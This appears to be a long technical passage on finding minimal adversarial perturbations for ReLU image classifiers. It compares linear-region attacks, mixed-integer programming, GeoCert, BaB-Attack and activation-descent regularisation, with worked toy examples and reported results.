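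The threshold falls whenever the attack improves, so finding a good example early reduces the computation needed for later programs. *Linear region attack* starts with the class of its initial adversarial example and then goes through the other rival classes in random order, which should help with this.

### Solving the dual on a graphics processor

The dual has one multiplier for each inequality, but the solver only has to search over μ. For any given μ, the best multipliers for the pixel range are

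α = max(0, x − Aᵀμ − 1) and β = max(0, Aᵀμ − x), taken pixel by pixel.

With these values, z is x − Aᵀμ with every pixel clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if a pixel of x − Aᵀμ is 1.2, then α is 0.2 and β is 0 for that pixel, and the pixel of z is 1. Clipping keeps the candidate z within the pixel range, but z may still violate the inequalities in Az ≤ b.

The gradient of q with respect to μ is Az − b, the list of amounts by which z violates each inequality. A gradient step thus raises the multipliers of violated inequalities and lowers those of inequalities with room to spare:

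μ ← max(0, μ + (Az − b)/L).

The "projection" in projected gradient ascent is the maximum with 0, which keeps the multipliers nonnegative, as required. The method is "accelerated" because after each step it moves the multipliers further in the direction they just changed. In the released code, the extra movement at iteration t is t/(t + 3) times the last change.

L measures how fast the gradient can change, and it sets the step size. It equals the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which the solver estimates with 20 iterations of the power method, each of which multiplies a vector by AᵀA and rescales it to length 1. The power method approaches the eigenvalue from below, so the steps can be slightly too long. According to a comment in the code of *linear region attack*, the solver might diverge for this reason and could be restarted with a larger L, but the programmers never enabled this remedy.

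In the toy region with h1 off and h2 on, the solver needs only one step. The three inequalities are −z2 ≤ −2 for the decision, and z1 ≤ 0 and −z2 ≤ −1 for the region. With all multipliers at 0, z is the test input (0.5, 0.5), which violates the inequalities by 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. L is 2, so the multipliers become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The new z is (0.25, 1.5), and the dual value is about 0.844. This z is neither inside the region nor misclassified, but the dual value is still a valid lower bound, and it exceeds 0.625, so the solver stops.

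This approach relies on the ℓ2 norm because its quadratic objective gives exactly one best z for each set of multipliers. The linear programs for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ don't have this property. Croce and colleagues say their attack would work with other norms given a fast solver, but they built and tested a solver only for ℓ2.

#### Working without the constraint matrix

Storing only the nonzero entries of A saves little memory in deep networks, even convolutional ones, because a unit in a late layer depends on a large part of the image. But the solver iterations and the power method use A only in the products Az and Aᵀμ. Automatic differentiation can compute both products without storing A, so the solver needs little more memory than the network.

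Rescaling is the only step that would benefit from having the whole matrix. A single L governs the step size for all inequalities, so if some rows of A are much longer than others, the inequalities with short rows take effect slowly. Croce and colleagues found that row norms typically grow from lower to upper layers. Dividing each row and its entry in b by the row's norm would fix this without changing the region, but each row takes a backward pass to compute, and there is one row per hidden unit.

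Since rows from the same layer have similar norms, the solver samples 10 rows per layer, averages their norms, and divides every row in the layer by that average. The CIFAR-10 network released with the code has nine ReLU layers and about 376,000 hidden units, so the solver computes 90 sampled rows and the 9 decision rows instead of all 376,000. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this is worse than rescaling each row individually but report that it is much better than no rescaling.

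*Linear region attack* scales up only the decision inequality, by a factor of 75 in its default settings. The factor applies both when the solver measures the violation and when the multiplier acts on z, so each step corrects this inequality 75² = 5,625 times as strongly as it would correct a row of length 1. The stated reason is that the decision inequality is the most important one, and that z satisfies it sooner after the scaling. An attacker needs a point that changes the decision, and such a point is still useful if it lies slightly outside the region. The drawback is that the scaling also raises L, which shortens the steps for all the other inequalities.

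#### Accuracy and speed

The solver runs for at most 500 iterations. It stops earlier if the dual value reaches the threshold, or if the dual value and ½‖z − x‖² agree to within a millionth and z satisfies the inequalities almost exactly. Croce and colleagues don't aim for an exact solution, and they found that 500 iterations give a reasonable one.

With the default 400 regions, an attack on a ten-class network requires up to 400 × 9 × 500 = 1.8 million iterations per image from a single starting point. How much early stopping reduces this depends on how soon the attack finds a good adversarial example.

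Croce and colleagues describe the new solver as roughly three orders of magnitude faster than the one from 2018. The older attack was written in MATLAB, ran on a CPU without parallel processing, and solved its quadratic programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. The speedup therefore reflects different hardware, a different algorithm and a lower standard of accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the dual method contributes by itself. The full attack was still slower than PGD or CW.

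### Checking the candidate on the real network

The solver's output z may not be an adversarial example, because an exact solution usually lies on the decision boundary, where two logits tie, and an approximate one may fall just short of it. The attack therefore runs z through the network and, if the class hasn't changed, tries points further along the line from x through z. It accepts a point only if it is closer to x than the best adversarial example found so far.

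In the toy network, the solution (1, 1.5) has a margin of exactly 0. Lengthening the perturbation by 1% gives (1.005, 1.51), where the margin is −0.025 and the network predicts the second class.

The released code also checks whether a shorter perturbation works. It tests 101 points on the line, from 0.9 to at most 1.1 times the candidate's perturbation, and keeps the shortest one that changes the class. If the factor 0.9 works, it tests another 100 points between there and x. A shorter perturbation can succeed if the solver has overshot the decision boundary, or if the line passes through another region where the rival class scores higher than the original class. The line search can find points in other regions because it evaluates the full network and isn't restricted to the region the solver searched.

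With this check, solver errors can't produce a false adversarial example. An inaccurate solver may still cause the attack to miss an improvement and report a longer perturbation than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Early stopping doesn't add to this error, apart from rounding, because the dual value is a lower bound for any nonnegative multipliers.

### In what sense the attack is gradient-free

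Croce and colleagues call their attack gradient-free in the sense that it is "not based on a gradient descent scheme". The description of their code says more broadly that the attack finds minimal perturbations "without doing gradient descent". Both statements need qualifying if taken literally, because the method uses derivatives in two places.

In the program for one region, the row V_k − V_c is the gradient of the rival class's logit minus the current class's logit with respect to the input. DeepFool uses the same gradient to estimate distances, and CW follows a similar one while its penalty is active. The region's inequalities also use the derivatives of every hidden unit's pre-activation.

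The solver updates the multipliers of the dual problem with up to 500 gradient steps per optimization program. The 2018 attack used Gurobi for this part, so its own code contained no such steps.

PGD optimizes a loss over inputs. It uses the gradient at the current image to choose the direction of each step, although the step may cross into regions where the gradient is different. Both versions of the region search instead use the same derivatives as coefficients of an affine function, together with inequalities that define exactly where this function is valid. The size of the gradient doesn't determine how far the search moves, and the calculation uses no softmax or cross-entropy.

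Seck and colleagues describe both of Croce and Hein's attacks as completely gradient-free because the attacks choose their next region at random. Their own attack, which they call a hybrid, solves the same kind of program inside each region but takes ordinary gradient steps to reach the next one.

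## Choosing regions by random sampling

After a region search has solved the programs for one region, it must select the next one. Both versions of the attack by Croce and Hein draw random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and search the regions that contain those points.

### Why the search doesn't step to the adjacent region

The solution of a region program usually lies on the region's border. According to Croce and Hein, it typically lies where several of the region's inequalities are tight (hold as equalities), so a search that follows the decision boundary has no single side to cross. If the solution touched only one side, the search could cross it, solve the program in the next region, and continue for as long as the perturbation gets shorter.

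In the toy network, two borders cross at the point (0, 1), where four regions meet, so a search that arrived there would have three other regions to choose from. In general, k borders that cross at a point separate roughly 2ᵏ regions around it, so a solution with 20 tight inequalities has about a million adjacent regions. According to Croce and Hein, the number of adjacent regions grows roughly exponentially in d − 1 − m, where m is the dimension of the face on which the solution lies. On a full side of the region, m = d − 1 and there is only one adjacent region.

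A small cube helps explain why so many inequalities are tight. For a point far from the cube, the nearest point of the cube is usually a corner, where d sides meet. Linear regions have more complicated shapes, but many are small compared with their distance from the test input, so the nearest allowed point tends to lie on many sides at once.

Even if there were enough compute to check every adjacent region, they might all give longer perturbations, and the search would then need another rule for choosing the next region.

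### The 2018 scheme

rLR-QP starts from the adversarial example that DeepFool finds, which usually lies slightly beyond the decision boundary. A binary search on the line between x and this example finds a point on the boundary, which must exist because the margin is continuous. DeepFool sometimes fails, as it did on 49 of 1,000 images for one adversarially trained MNIST network. The attack then searches the line from x to the all-black image instead.

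Next, the attack solves the programs for the region that contains x, because this region sometimes holds the minimal perturbation. The shortest perturbation found so far becomes the current best, with length u. The attack then alternates between exploration and local search.

To explore, the attack keeps a pool of n1 perturbations, all initially copies of the current best. It draws n2 random points around each one, solves the programs for the regions containing those points, and does this n3 times. A new solution replaces the longest perturbation in the pool if it is shorter than both that perturbation and 1.5u. This limit lets the pool hold solutions up to 50% longer than the best, which keeps the search from concentrating on one neighbourhood too early. Because the pool starts as identical copies, a solution worse than the current best can enter only after the best has improved.

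For local search, the attack draws n2 points around only the current best point. Croce and Hein's pseudocode uses the same radius for both steps, which is u in the first round, u/2 in the second and u/3 in the third. They describe local search as a search in a smaller neighbourhood, but it is smaller only in that it has one centre instead of n1.

Each random point lies in a uniformly random direction from the centre of the ball, at a uniformly random distance up to the radius. Drawing points uniformly from the ball's volume would almost never produce a small step, because in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.09% of its radius.

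The number of rounds is n4, which gives a cap on the number of regions. One round of exploration draws n1·n2 points n3 times, and local search adds n2 more, for a total of n2·(n1·n3 + 1) points. Adding the region of x itself, the attack checks at most

1 + (n1·n3 + 1)·n2·n4

regions. Croce and Hein use n1 = n2 = 10, n3 = 5 and n4 = 3, so each round draws 510 points and the cap is 1,531. The true number can be lower, because several points may fall in the same region and the attack doesn't check a region twice.

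On the toy network, the binary search pulls DeepFool's result back to (2, 0.5), and the input's own region contains no closer adversarial point. In the first round, the attack samples points up to 1.5 away from (2, 0.5), and about one in five lands in the region where both hidden units are on. Solving the program for that region gives the minimal perturbation, which has length 1.118. With 100 points in this round, the attack is almost certain to find the region. An image network has far too many regions for random sampling to be this reliable.

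### Seven runs on 79 hard images

Croce and Hein tested whether searching more regions would help rLR-QP on an adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, where it had often found longer perturbations than CW. They divided the length of CW's perturbation by the length of rLR-QP's, so a ratio below 1 means CW's was shorter. The ratio was below 0.95 for 79 of the first 1,000 test images. They ran rLR-QP six more times on these images, each time starting from the previous result and considering only the class of that starting point.

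| Stage | Mean ratio | Images where rLR-QP beats CW | Largest gain on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| DeepFool and binary search | 0.511 | 0 | – |
| Run 1 | 0.865 | 0 | – |
| Run 2 | 0.905 | 15 | 44.5% |
| Run 3 | 0.908 | 16 | 21.2% |
| Run 4 | 0.912 | 18 | 12.9% |
| Run 5 | 0.918 | 20 | 45.7% |
| Run 6 | 0.927 | 23 | 30.1% |
| Run 7 | 0.930 | 24 | 31.4% |

The zero after the first run follows from how Croce and Hein selected the images. Most of the improvement over DeepFool came in that first run, and the binary search contributed very little. Later runs greatly improved the results for some images, while the average improvement rose slowly. Croce and Hein expected more runs to improve the results further, and the large gains on single images as late as the seventh run support this expectation.

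The search also got stuck in this experiment. After seven runs and up to about 10,700 regions, rLR-QP had still not beaten CW on 55 of the 79 images. The lowest ratio stayed at 0.550 from the third run to the seventh, so on at least one image the last four runs found nothing better, although CW had found a perturbation little more than half as long. This may be partly because the reruns were restricted to one rival class, while the shorter perturbation could lead to a different one.

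Croce and Hein measured the benefit of restarting, which doesn't quite test their conclusion that a longer run, with a larger n4, can give better solutions. Each new run resets the sampling radius to u and refills the pool with copies of the best perturbation, whereas extra rounds within one run would use smaller and smaller radii.

### The 2019 scheme

The Linear Region attack replaces the pool with several separate searches, each following a single best point, and no longer needs DeepFool. Croce and colleagues rank the rival classes by their logits at x and take the top M. For each class, they find the correctly classified training image of that class nearest to x, then use a binary search on the line between the two images to reach the decision boundary. The attacker therefore needs the network's weights and either the training data or similar images.

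Their budgets for the main experiments were:

| Dataset | Starting points (M) | Regions per starting point | Cap on regions per image | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 6 |
| German traffic signs | 15 | 500 | 7,500 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 9 |

The released code, *linear region attack*, has a simpler default. It starts from the nearest training image that has a different label from x and that the network also assigns to a different class. It then tests 100 evenly spaced points on the line from that image to x and keeps the point closest to x that changes the network's decision. If the line crosses the decision boundary several times, this is more reliable than a binary search, which may end at any of the crossings.

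#### Drawing the next point

Croce and colleagues reason that the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so there are probably other boundary points near the current best, some of them closer to x. Let y = x + δ be the best adversarial example so far, and let t be the vector of length 1 that points from y back towards x. The attack draws a random vector s, also of length 1 and perpendicular to t, and an angle θ between 0 and π. With probability 1 − q it reverses the sign of θ. The next point is

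y + ‖δ‖·X^γ·(sin θ · t + cos θ · s),

where X is uniform on [0, 1].

A step has a component towards x if θ is positive and away from x if θ is negative. The parameter q controls how often each happens. At q = 0.5 both are equally likely, and at q = 1 every step has a component towards x. Croce and colleagues use q = 0.8.

The fifth of the samples that lean away from x can still be useful, because the sampled point only selects the region and the program still measures distance from x. In the toy network, suppose the current best is (2, 0.5) and the attack draws (3, 1.2), which is 2.6 from the test input. Both hidden units are on at that point, so the program still returns the minimal perturbation.

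The parameter γ controls the step length. With γ = 1, lengths are uniform between 0 and ‖δ‖. With γ = 6, half of the steps are shorter than 1.6% of ‖δ‖, but one in ten is longer than 53% of it. With γ = 9, the median falls to 0.2%. A single value of γ thus mixes very local steps with occasional long ones. The 2018 attack used a pool and a shrinking radius to get this mix.

#### The cache of activation patterns

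Very short steps may land in a region the attack has already searched. With γ = 6, about a fifth of the steps are shorter than a ten-thousandth of ‖δ‖. The attack therefore stores the activation pattern of every region it has checked and compares each new point's pattern with the stored ones. If it finds a match, it skips the region programs, which take most of the running time. The skipped sample still counts towards the budget of 400 or 500 samples.

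*linear region attack* has no such cache, so it may solve the same programs again. It also doesn't check the region around the original input, a step mentioned only in a comment marked "maybe". The code doesn't clip sampled points to the pixel range, so some samples may be wasted on regions that contain no valid image.

### How much q and γ matter

Croce and colleagues varied one parameter at a time on the normally trained MNIST and traffic-sign networks and measured the median, mean and maximum perturbation length as the number of regions grew.

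On MNIST, values of q from 0.5 to 1 ended with similar results. Values of γ from 3 to 9 also performed about the same, but γ = 2 converged noticeably more slowly and γ = 1 gave much longer perturbations. Uniform step lengths, as in the 2018 attack, were therefore a poor choice for this network.

On the traffic signs, all values of γ from 1 to 9 worked about equally well. Larger values of q led to faster convergence, although the longest perturbation was slightly worse at q = 1 than at q = 0.8. After about 15 regions, the results were almost the same as the final ones. Croce and colleagues take the quick convergence and the small effect of γ as signs that the traffic-sign network is easier to attack, though they don't say how many regions were needed for MNIST.

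The 2019 paper describes q = 0.5 as the sampling scheme of the 2018 attack, which is only loosely correct. In 784 dimensions, a uniformly random direction is almost perpendicular to the line towards x, with a component of about 1/28 along that line. The 2019 formula draws the angle uniformly, so even at q = 0.5 the component averages 0.64 in size, towards or away from x. This may be a larger change than the choice of q, and the comparison as described doesn't isolate its effect.

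Croce and colleagues also note that nearly all settings converged to the same or very similar values, which they take as evidence that the random choices don't make the attack unreliable. This agreement means users don't have to tune q or γ carefully. It is weaker evidence that the perturbations are minimal, because every setting samples around its current best in much the same way and could miss the same regions. The tests also used only normally trained networks, whereas the 79 hard images came from an adversarially trained one.

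### The bias towards large regions

Both schemes choose regions indirectly, by sampling random points. Larger regions are more likely to contain a sampled point, so both schemes favour them. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage, because a limited number of programs then covers as much of the input space as possible.

In high dimensions, the bias toward wide regions is severe. If two regions in 784 dimensions have the same shape but one is 1% narrower in every direction, the narrower one has only about 1/2,600 of the other's volume, since 0.99⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.0004. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in a region, at least one of 1,531 samples will land there about 0.15% of the time. Both schemes draw more points close to the current best than uniform sampling would, which helps with small regions nearby, but among regions at a similar distance, the wide ones still receive most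 of the samples.

If the minimal perturbation ends in one of the small regions, the attack will probably miss it. The error may still be small, because the decision boundary often continues into a larger neighbouring region, where the program may find a perturbation that is only slightly longer. The bias did no harm on two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, where rLR-QP found the exact minimum for all 50 images on which Croce and Hein compared it with an exact solver. But networks of that size are the easiest test of a sampling scheme, and Croce and Hein had no exact minimum to compare with for the larger ones.

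## Searching activation patterns systematically

Random sampling can find the minimal perturbation, but it can't show that no closer adversarial example exists. Other methods search the activation patterns in an order that lets them rule out patterns permanently. Mixed-integer programming and the GeoCert algorithm run until they have an exact answer, which restricts them to small networks or to networks that training has made easy to analyse. BaB-Attack and activation-descent regularisation aim to find adversarial examples sooner and don't guarantee an exact answer.

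### Mixed-integer programming

The mixed-integer program that Seck and colleagues start from uses one large constant M for every ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace M with two bounds per unit. Suppose a unit's pre-activation u stays between u_min and u_max for every input the attacker may use. Its output h and state s then satisfy

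h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ u_max·s, h ≤ u − u_min·(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

As with M, setting s to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting s to 1 forces h to equal u.

The full program adds the pixel range, the decision inequality for a rival class, and the equations that connect the layers. It can minimise the size of δ directly or check whether any perturbation of size ε succeeds. In the second case, a binary search over ε finds the minimum size.

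The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex and gives a bound on the best possible solution. It then picks a unit, splits the problem into one branch with s = 0 and one with s = 1, and computes a bound for each. It drops a branch when the bound shows that the branch can't contain a better solution than the best one found so far. The result is exact if the solver finishes, but in the worst case the solver has to examine every combination of states.

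Many units don't need a state variable. If u_min is at least 0, the unit is always on and h equals u. If u_max is at most 0, the unit is always off and h is 0. Take the toy network at the test input (0.5, 0.5), with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.4. The first unit's pre-activation lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the second's between −0.9 and −0.1, so the first is always on and the second is always off. The margin is then 2 − x1, which is at least 1.1, so the network is robust to these perturbations. With perturbations of up to 0.9, both pre-activations can change sign, so both units need a variable.

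Tjeng and colleagues first compute the bounds with fast interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for units whose sign is still uncertain. On an MNIST network with 4,804 hidden units, their method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced the two bounds with a single symmetric constant, it took 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing bounds.

The exact answers show how much PGD misses. Tjeng and colleagues trained networks of this architecture for four values of ε, using a method designed to make certificates possible, and resolved every test image:

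| ε | Error without perturbation | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is derived from the others and counts only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation. PGD was more likely to fail to find an adversarial example for an image whose minimal perturbation was close to ε.

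The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, partly because the network misclassified 72.93% of them without any perturbation, and those need no search.

The running time depends more on the number of uncertain units than on the size of the network. In the 4,804-unit network trained for certificates at ε = 0.1, an average of 121 units were uncertain. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had an average of 546, and the average time was 136 seconds instead of 3.5. On that network, the solver failed to decide 3% of the images within the limit of 20 minutes per image.

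Even so, this was a large advance over the earlier solver Reluplex, which could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Minimising the perturbation without a fixed ε is harder, since there is no small ball to limit the pre-activations. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could solve the ℓ1 version only on its smaller MNIST networks, although its formulation solved more problems, and faster, than the one with a large constant. Researchers are still looking for better formulations, and *FormuEvo* (2026) uses the ℓ1 problem as a test case for having a language model propose them.

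### GeoCert: growing a ball across regions

GeoCert, the algorithm that Jordan and colleagues built on their result about how regions meet, starts at the test input and works outwards:

1. Compute the region that contains x, cut off where the decision changes. Find the distance from x to each of its sides, and put the sides in a queue with the nearest first.
2. Take the nearest side from the queue. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the size of the minimal perturbation.
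3. Otherwise, cross it. If the region beyond is new, add that region's sides to the queue and return to step 2.

On the toy network, with ℓ2 distances, the search goes as follows:

| Side taken from the queue | Distance | Region opened |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, where x2 ≤ 1 | 0.5 | both units off |
| x2 = 1, where x1 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | both units on |
| x2 = 1, where x1 ≤ 0 | 0.707 | h1 off, h2 on |
| x1 = 0, where x2 ≥ 1 | 0.707 | none, both neighbours already open |
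| decision boundary x1 + 2·x2 = 4 | 1.118 | search ends |

The order is correct because the distances in the second column never decrease. Consider a straight line from x to the nearest point on any side of a newly opened region. That point lies outside the regions opened earlier, so the line must leave them through a side that was already in the queue. The crossing point is no farther from x than the end of the line, so at least one side already in the queue is as near as the new side or nearer. The first piece of decision boundary to leave the queue is therefore the nearest one.

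GeoCert therefore also has a valid lower bound at every step. When it takes a side at distance 0.707, no adversarial example can be closer than that. It still gives a certificate if stopped early, which rLR-QP never provides.

With distance alone, the search has to open every region that the ball touches before it reaches the decision boundary. Jordan and colleagues reduce this number with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin m can change. They rank each side by the smallest value, over its points y, of

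‖y − x‖ + m(y)/L.

The margin can't reach zero within m(y)/L of y, so the distance from x to y plus m(y)/L is a lower bound on the distance from x to any adversarial example beyond y. With several rival classes, the bound uses the smallest m(y)/L among them. The straight-line argument still works, because moving away from x raises the distance term at least as fast as it can lower the margin term.

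In the toy network, L is √5. The test input has a margin of 1.5, so the lower bound starts at 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.671 instead of 0. The side x2 = 1 ranks at 1.118 and the side x1 = 0 at 1.394. GeoCert crosses x2 = 1, finds the decision boundary at a distance of 1.118, and stops after opening two regions instead of four.

Searching each region may require solving one convex program per hidden unit. GeoCert avoids many of these by first running a quick attack, then ignoring sides that are farther away than the adversarial example the attack finds. It also skips units that can't change state within that distance.

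Jordan and colleagues timed GeoCert against the mixed-integer method on 128 MNIST images, with two networks that tell 1s from 7s:

| Hidden units | Norm | Mean minimal perturbation | GeoCert | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | ℓ2 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | ℓ2 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

Both methods are exact, so they find the same distances, but GeoCert was slower every time. In the ℓ2 examples that Jordan and colleagues show, GeoCert's perturbations were on average 31.6% shorter than CW's.

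They claim that GeoCert has an advantage when time is short. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither method finished in five minutes, and GeoCert had the larger lower bound on every image they tried. In one case, GeoCert proved a bound of 2.251 and the mixed-integer method proved 2.0. The mixed-integer method tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not prove a bound between 2 and 4. A finer set of radii might have removed much of the difference.

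These networks also had few regions. On the 70-unit network for 1s and 7s, GeoCert opened 5.1 regions per image on average, or 4.2 with the Lipschitz ranking. On a 40-unit network for all ten digits, the ranking cut the average from 90.3 to 27.5. When Jordan and colleagues let the ball grow until it covered every valid image, they found at most 73 regions in the 70-unit network. They had trained the networks with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero and probably partly explains the low counts. Ordinary networks with thousands of units have far more regions near each image, and GeoCert has not been shown to work on them.

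### BaB-Attack: bounding many patterns at once

GeoCert opens regions one at a time, while branch and bound can discard many patterns with one calculation. In the toy network with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.6, h1 is at most 1.1 and h2 at most 0.1. The margin 2 − h1 − 2·h2 is then at least 0.7, which rules out all four patterns. With perturbations of up to 0.9, the limits rise to 1.4 and 0.4 and the bound falls to −0.2, so the search has to branch. With h1 off, the bound is 1.2, which rules out both patterns in that branch. With h1 on and h2 off, the bound is 0.6, which rules out a third pattern. The remaining pattern has both units on, and solving its linear program gives the adversarial example (1.4, 1.4).

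Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) turn this procedure into an attack, BaB-Attack, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. BaB-Attack fixes an ℓ∞ limit ε and looks for any input within it that has a negative margin, rather than for the smallest perturbation.

The bounds come from α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on GPUs. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between straight lines and passes the bounds through the network layer by layer. These bounds are looser than those a mixed-integer solver could find, but a GPU can compute thousands of them at once.

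Verifiers usually branch next on the set with the worst bound. This produces a wide, shallow tree, which suits a proof because the verifier only needs to raise every bound above zero. An attack has to reach the bottom of the tree, where every ReLU's state is fixed and a pattern corresponds to one linear region. BaB-Attack uses three techniques to reach it.

Beam search fixes eight more units at a time, splitting each set of patterns into 2⁸ = 256 smaller sets. The attack discards sets with a positive bound and randomly keeps a limited number of the others, with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 × bound). A set with bound −10 is about 2.2 times as likely to be kept as one with bound −2. Before all the units are fixed, the attack passes promising sets to Gurobi, which solves the smaller remaining mixed-integer program.

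**Diving** fixes further units by guesswork. The attack keeps a pool of near misses, which are inputs within ε whose margin is small but still positive. The first ones come from running PGD from varied starting points. If a unit has the same state in all the near misses, the attack fixes it in that state, on the guess that an adversarial example shares it. The guess can be wrong, so a failed dive doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

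**Neighbourhood search** starts from the bottom of the tree. It takes one near miss, keeps most of its activation pattern, and frees the units whose states differ across the pool of near misses. Gurobi then searches for the best combination of states for those units. If the result still isn't adversarial, it goes into the pool.

The published threshold for neighbourhood search is 0, which would free every unit if taken literally. Presumably the search is meant to free only the units on which at least two near misses differ. In that case, diving and neighbourhood search fix the same units for a given pool, but neighbourhood search explores a larger space because it doesn't add the beam's restrictions.

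#### Results on the images that other methods left undecided

Zhang and colleagues tested six networks, mostly adversarially trained, on all 10,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 test images. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning. They then removed the images that α,β-CROWN could certify. For each remaining "hard" image, they gave BaB-Attack and a plain mixed-integer attack an hour.

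| Network | ε | Hard images | Broken by mixed-integer attack (mean time) | Broken by BaB-Attack (mean time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

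BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard images and the mixed-integer attack broke 56. The best of six other attacks on the same images was Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and broke 7. Searching activation patterns therefore finds adversarial examples that very thorough searches over inputs miss.

The effect on measured robustness is small, though. On network B, the 32 extra successes lower the upper bound on robust accuracy from 73.6% to 73.3%, the largest change for any of the six networks. Most hard images stay undecided. For network F, robust accuracy could still be anywhere from 9.0% to 20.8%. These undecided images may be robust but not proven so, or BaB-Attack may have missed their adversarial examples.

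BaB-Attack was 9 to 18 times faster than the mixed-integer attack on five of the networks and less than twice as fast on network A. Each attack's average time covers only the images it broke, so the two averages don't always cover the same images. Both attacks had eight processor cores, but BaB-Attack also used a graphics card for its beam search. However, the mixed-integer attack was stronger than the 2017 version because Zhang and colleagues gave it tighter bounds from the verifier.

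Neighbourhood search contributed most of the successes. On network B, beam search with random choices found adversarial examples for 4 images, and guiding it with the verifier's bounds raised this to 6. Adding diving to the guided search raised the total to 10, while adding neighbourhood search instead raised it to 31. Combining guidance, diving and neighbourhood search raised it to 32. So the most useful starting points were inputs that were almost adversarial, many of which came from gradient attacks that need little compute.

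All six networks are small, with two convolutional layers and at most a few thousand hidden units. BaB-Attack can easily take minutes per image, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images that faster attacks can't break. Returning to the sets that the beam dropped could make it exact, but they think this would take too much time and memory to be feasible.

### Activation patterns inside gradient descent

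PGD's gradient is correct only within the current linear region. In the toy network with ε = 0.9, a unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, so PGD never moves the input that would turn it on. PGD succeeds only if its random start has x1 above 0 and x2 above 1, which happens about 17% of the time.

Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, address this by letting gradient descent change the activation pattern. They replace each ReLU with a switch that multiplies the pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1. This number is a steep sigmoid of a new variable η, so it is close to 1 when η is above ½ and close to 0 when η is below ½.

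The method changes the input and all the switches together. Its objective combines the usual attack loss, computed with the switches in place of the ReLUs, with a penalty for every unit whose switch disagrees with its true state. The penalty grows with the input's distance from that unit's border, so it pulls the input towards the border and into the region that the switches describe. It also pulls the switches back towards the true states. The penalty's weight increases while substantial disagreement remains. If the gradient for a layer's switches becomes very small, the method adds random noise to those switches.

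The method is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example or a lower bound, and a failed run is no stronger evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run. It scales further than the others in this group because it solves no programs. Yu and Gao applied it to a Wide ResNet-50-2 on ImageNet, but only with switches for the last layer.

On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, the new method succeeded on 27.93% of images at ε = 0.2, compared with 4.92% for PGD. On networks with ordinary training, the two performed about equally well.

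The PGD baseline was probably weak. Yu and Gao ran PGD until it converged, but they report no random restarts and no comparison with AutoAttack. In the toy example, 20 restarts raise PGD's chance of success from 17% to about 98%. On MNIST, each step of the new method took about 17 times as long as a PGD step, so PGD could have made about 17 runs with the same number of steps in the time the new method took for one.

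Results on other networks support the same conclusion. If at least as many images were breakable as the method broke, PGD missed at least 82% of them here, compared with 18% in the exact measurements by Tjeng and colleagues at the same ε. On MNIST network A, the strong attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran broke 1,576 images and left only 47 undecided, so they missed at most 3%. In one of Yu and Gao's examples, PGD evidently stalled, raising the cross-entropy loss only from 0.003 to 0.021, while their method reached 22.03. The experiment is good evidence that switches help a single gradient run escape when it stalls, but it doesn't show that they find anything PGD with many restarts would miss.

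### Current verifiers as attackers

A verifier has to look for counterexamples as well as proofs, since no proof exists for an input that isn't robust. Under the current rules of the annual VNN-COMP competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, while the 2026 report lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

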